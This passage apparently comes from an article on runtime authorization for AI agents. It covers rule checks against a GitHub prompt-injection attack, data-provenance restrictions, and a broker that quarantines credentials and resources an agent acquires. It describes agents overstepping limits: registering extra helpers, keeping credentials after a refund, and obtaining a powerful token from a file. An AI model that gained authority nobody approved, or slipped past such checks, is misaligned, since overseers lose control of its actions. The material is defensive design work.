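These rules would have blocked the GitHub attack as soon as the agent tried to open a private repository. Text in the model's context can change the model's requests but not the rules. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a similar system called Progent can narrow an agent's rules automatically during a task but needs approval to widen them.

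The check can run in the host, in a gateway or in the MCP server. A gateway can read the tool's name from the `Mcp-Name` header, but it has to parse the body to find out which repository the call concerns. An agent may bypass the gateway, so using both the rules and a narrow token is safer than using either alone.

Checks on arguments can miss wrong content in a permitted call. A rule about repositories allows a comment in `web-shop` whether it contains a thank-you note or a password. Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision should combine a record of who delegated which authority with a record of where the information came from. The check could then refuse a comment because a stranger's issue prompted it, even though the user has allowed the agent to comment.

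Sharma and colleagues name CaMeL and FIDES as systems that restrict where data from untrusted sources may go. Such restrictions address the GitHub attack more directly than a list of permitted tools does, but they are hard to tune because users often want the agent to reply to a stranger's issue. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and still count enforcement at the time of the call among the main unsolved problems.

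### Calls that return new authority

An authorization check can correctly approve a call but miss a problem in what the call returns. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computing instance. The price, order and delivery are all valid, but the cloud provider returns an instance with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which gives the agent authority that nobody approved.

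Price limits don't catch every case. An agent allowed only one helper could register four free ones under different names. An agent could also get a refund for a service and keep the credential that came with it.

Zhu and Wang propose that a broker quarantine whatever the provider returns. Before activating the new resource, the broker checks with the provider what the resource can actually do and compares this, together with everything the agent already has, against the task's limits. If the provider's information is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine. The agent receives a handle that works through the broker instead of the credential itself.

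Some cloud platforms already partly separate permission to create a resource from permission to give it access. Amazon's, for instance, requires one permission to start a server and another to assign it a particular role. Zhu and Wang want the same separation for accounts, credentials, online services and other agents, whichever company provides them.

In the main test, their reference implementation accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test, an MCP client requested new containers (isolated environments for running programs). Both legitimate requests succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container. The researchers created these cases, so the results show that the software follows the design, but they don't measure how often real providers return more than an agent asked for.

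The design also covers only the kinds of acquisition registered with the broker. PocketOS's agent got its powerful token by reading a file, which a broker that monitors the creation of cloud servers and accounts would probably have treated as an ordinary read.
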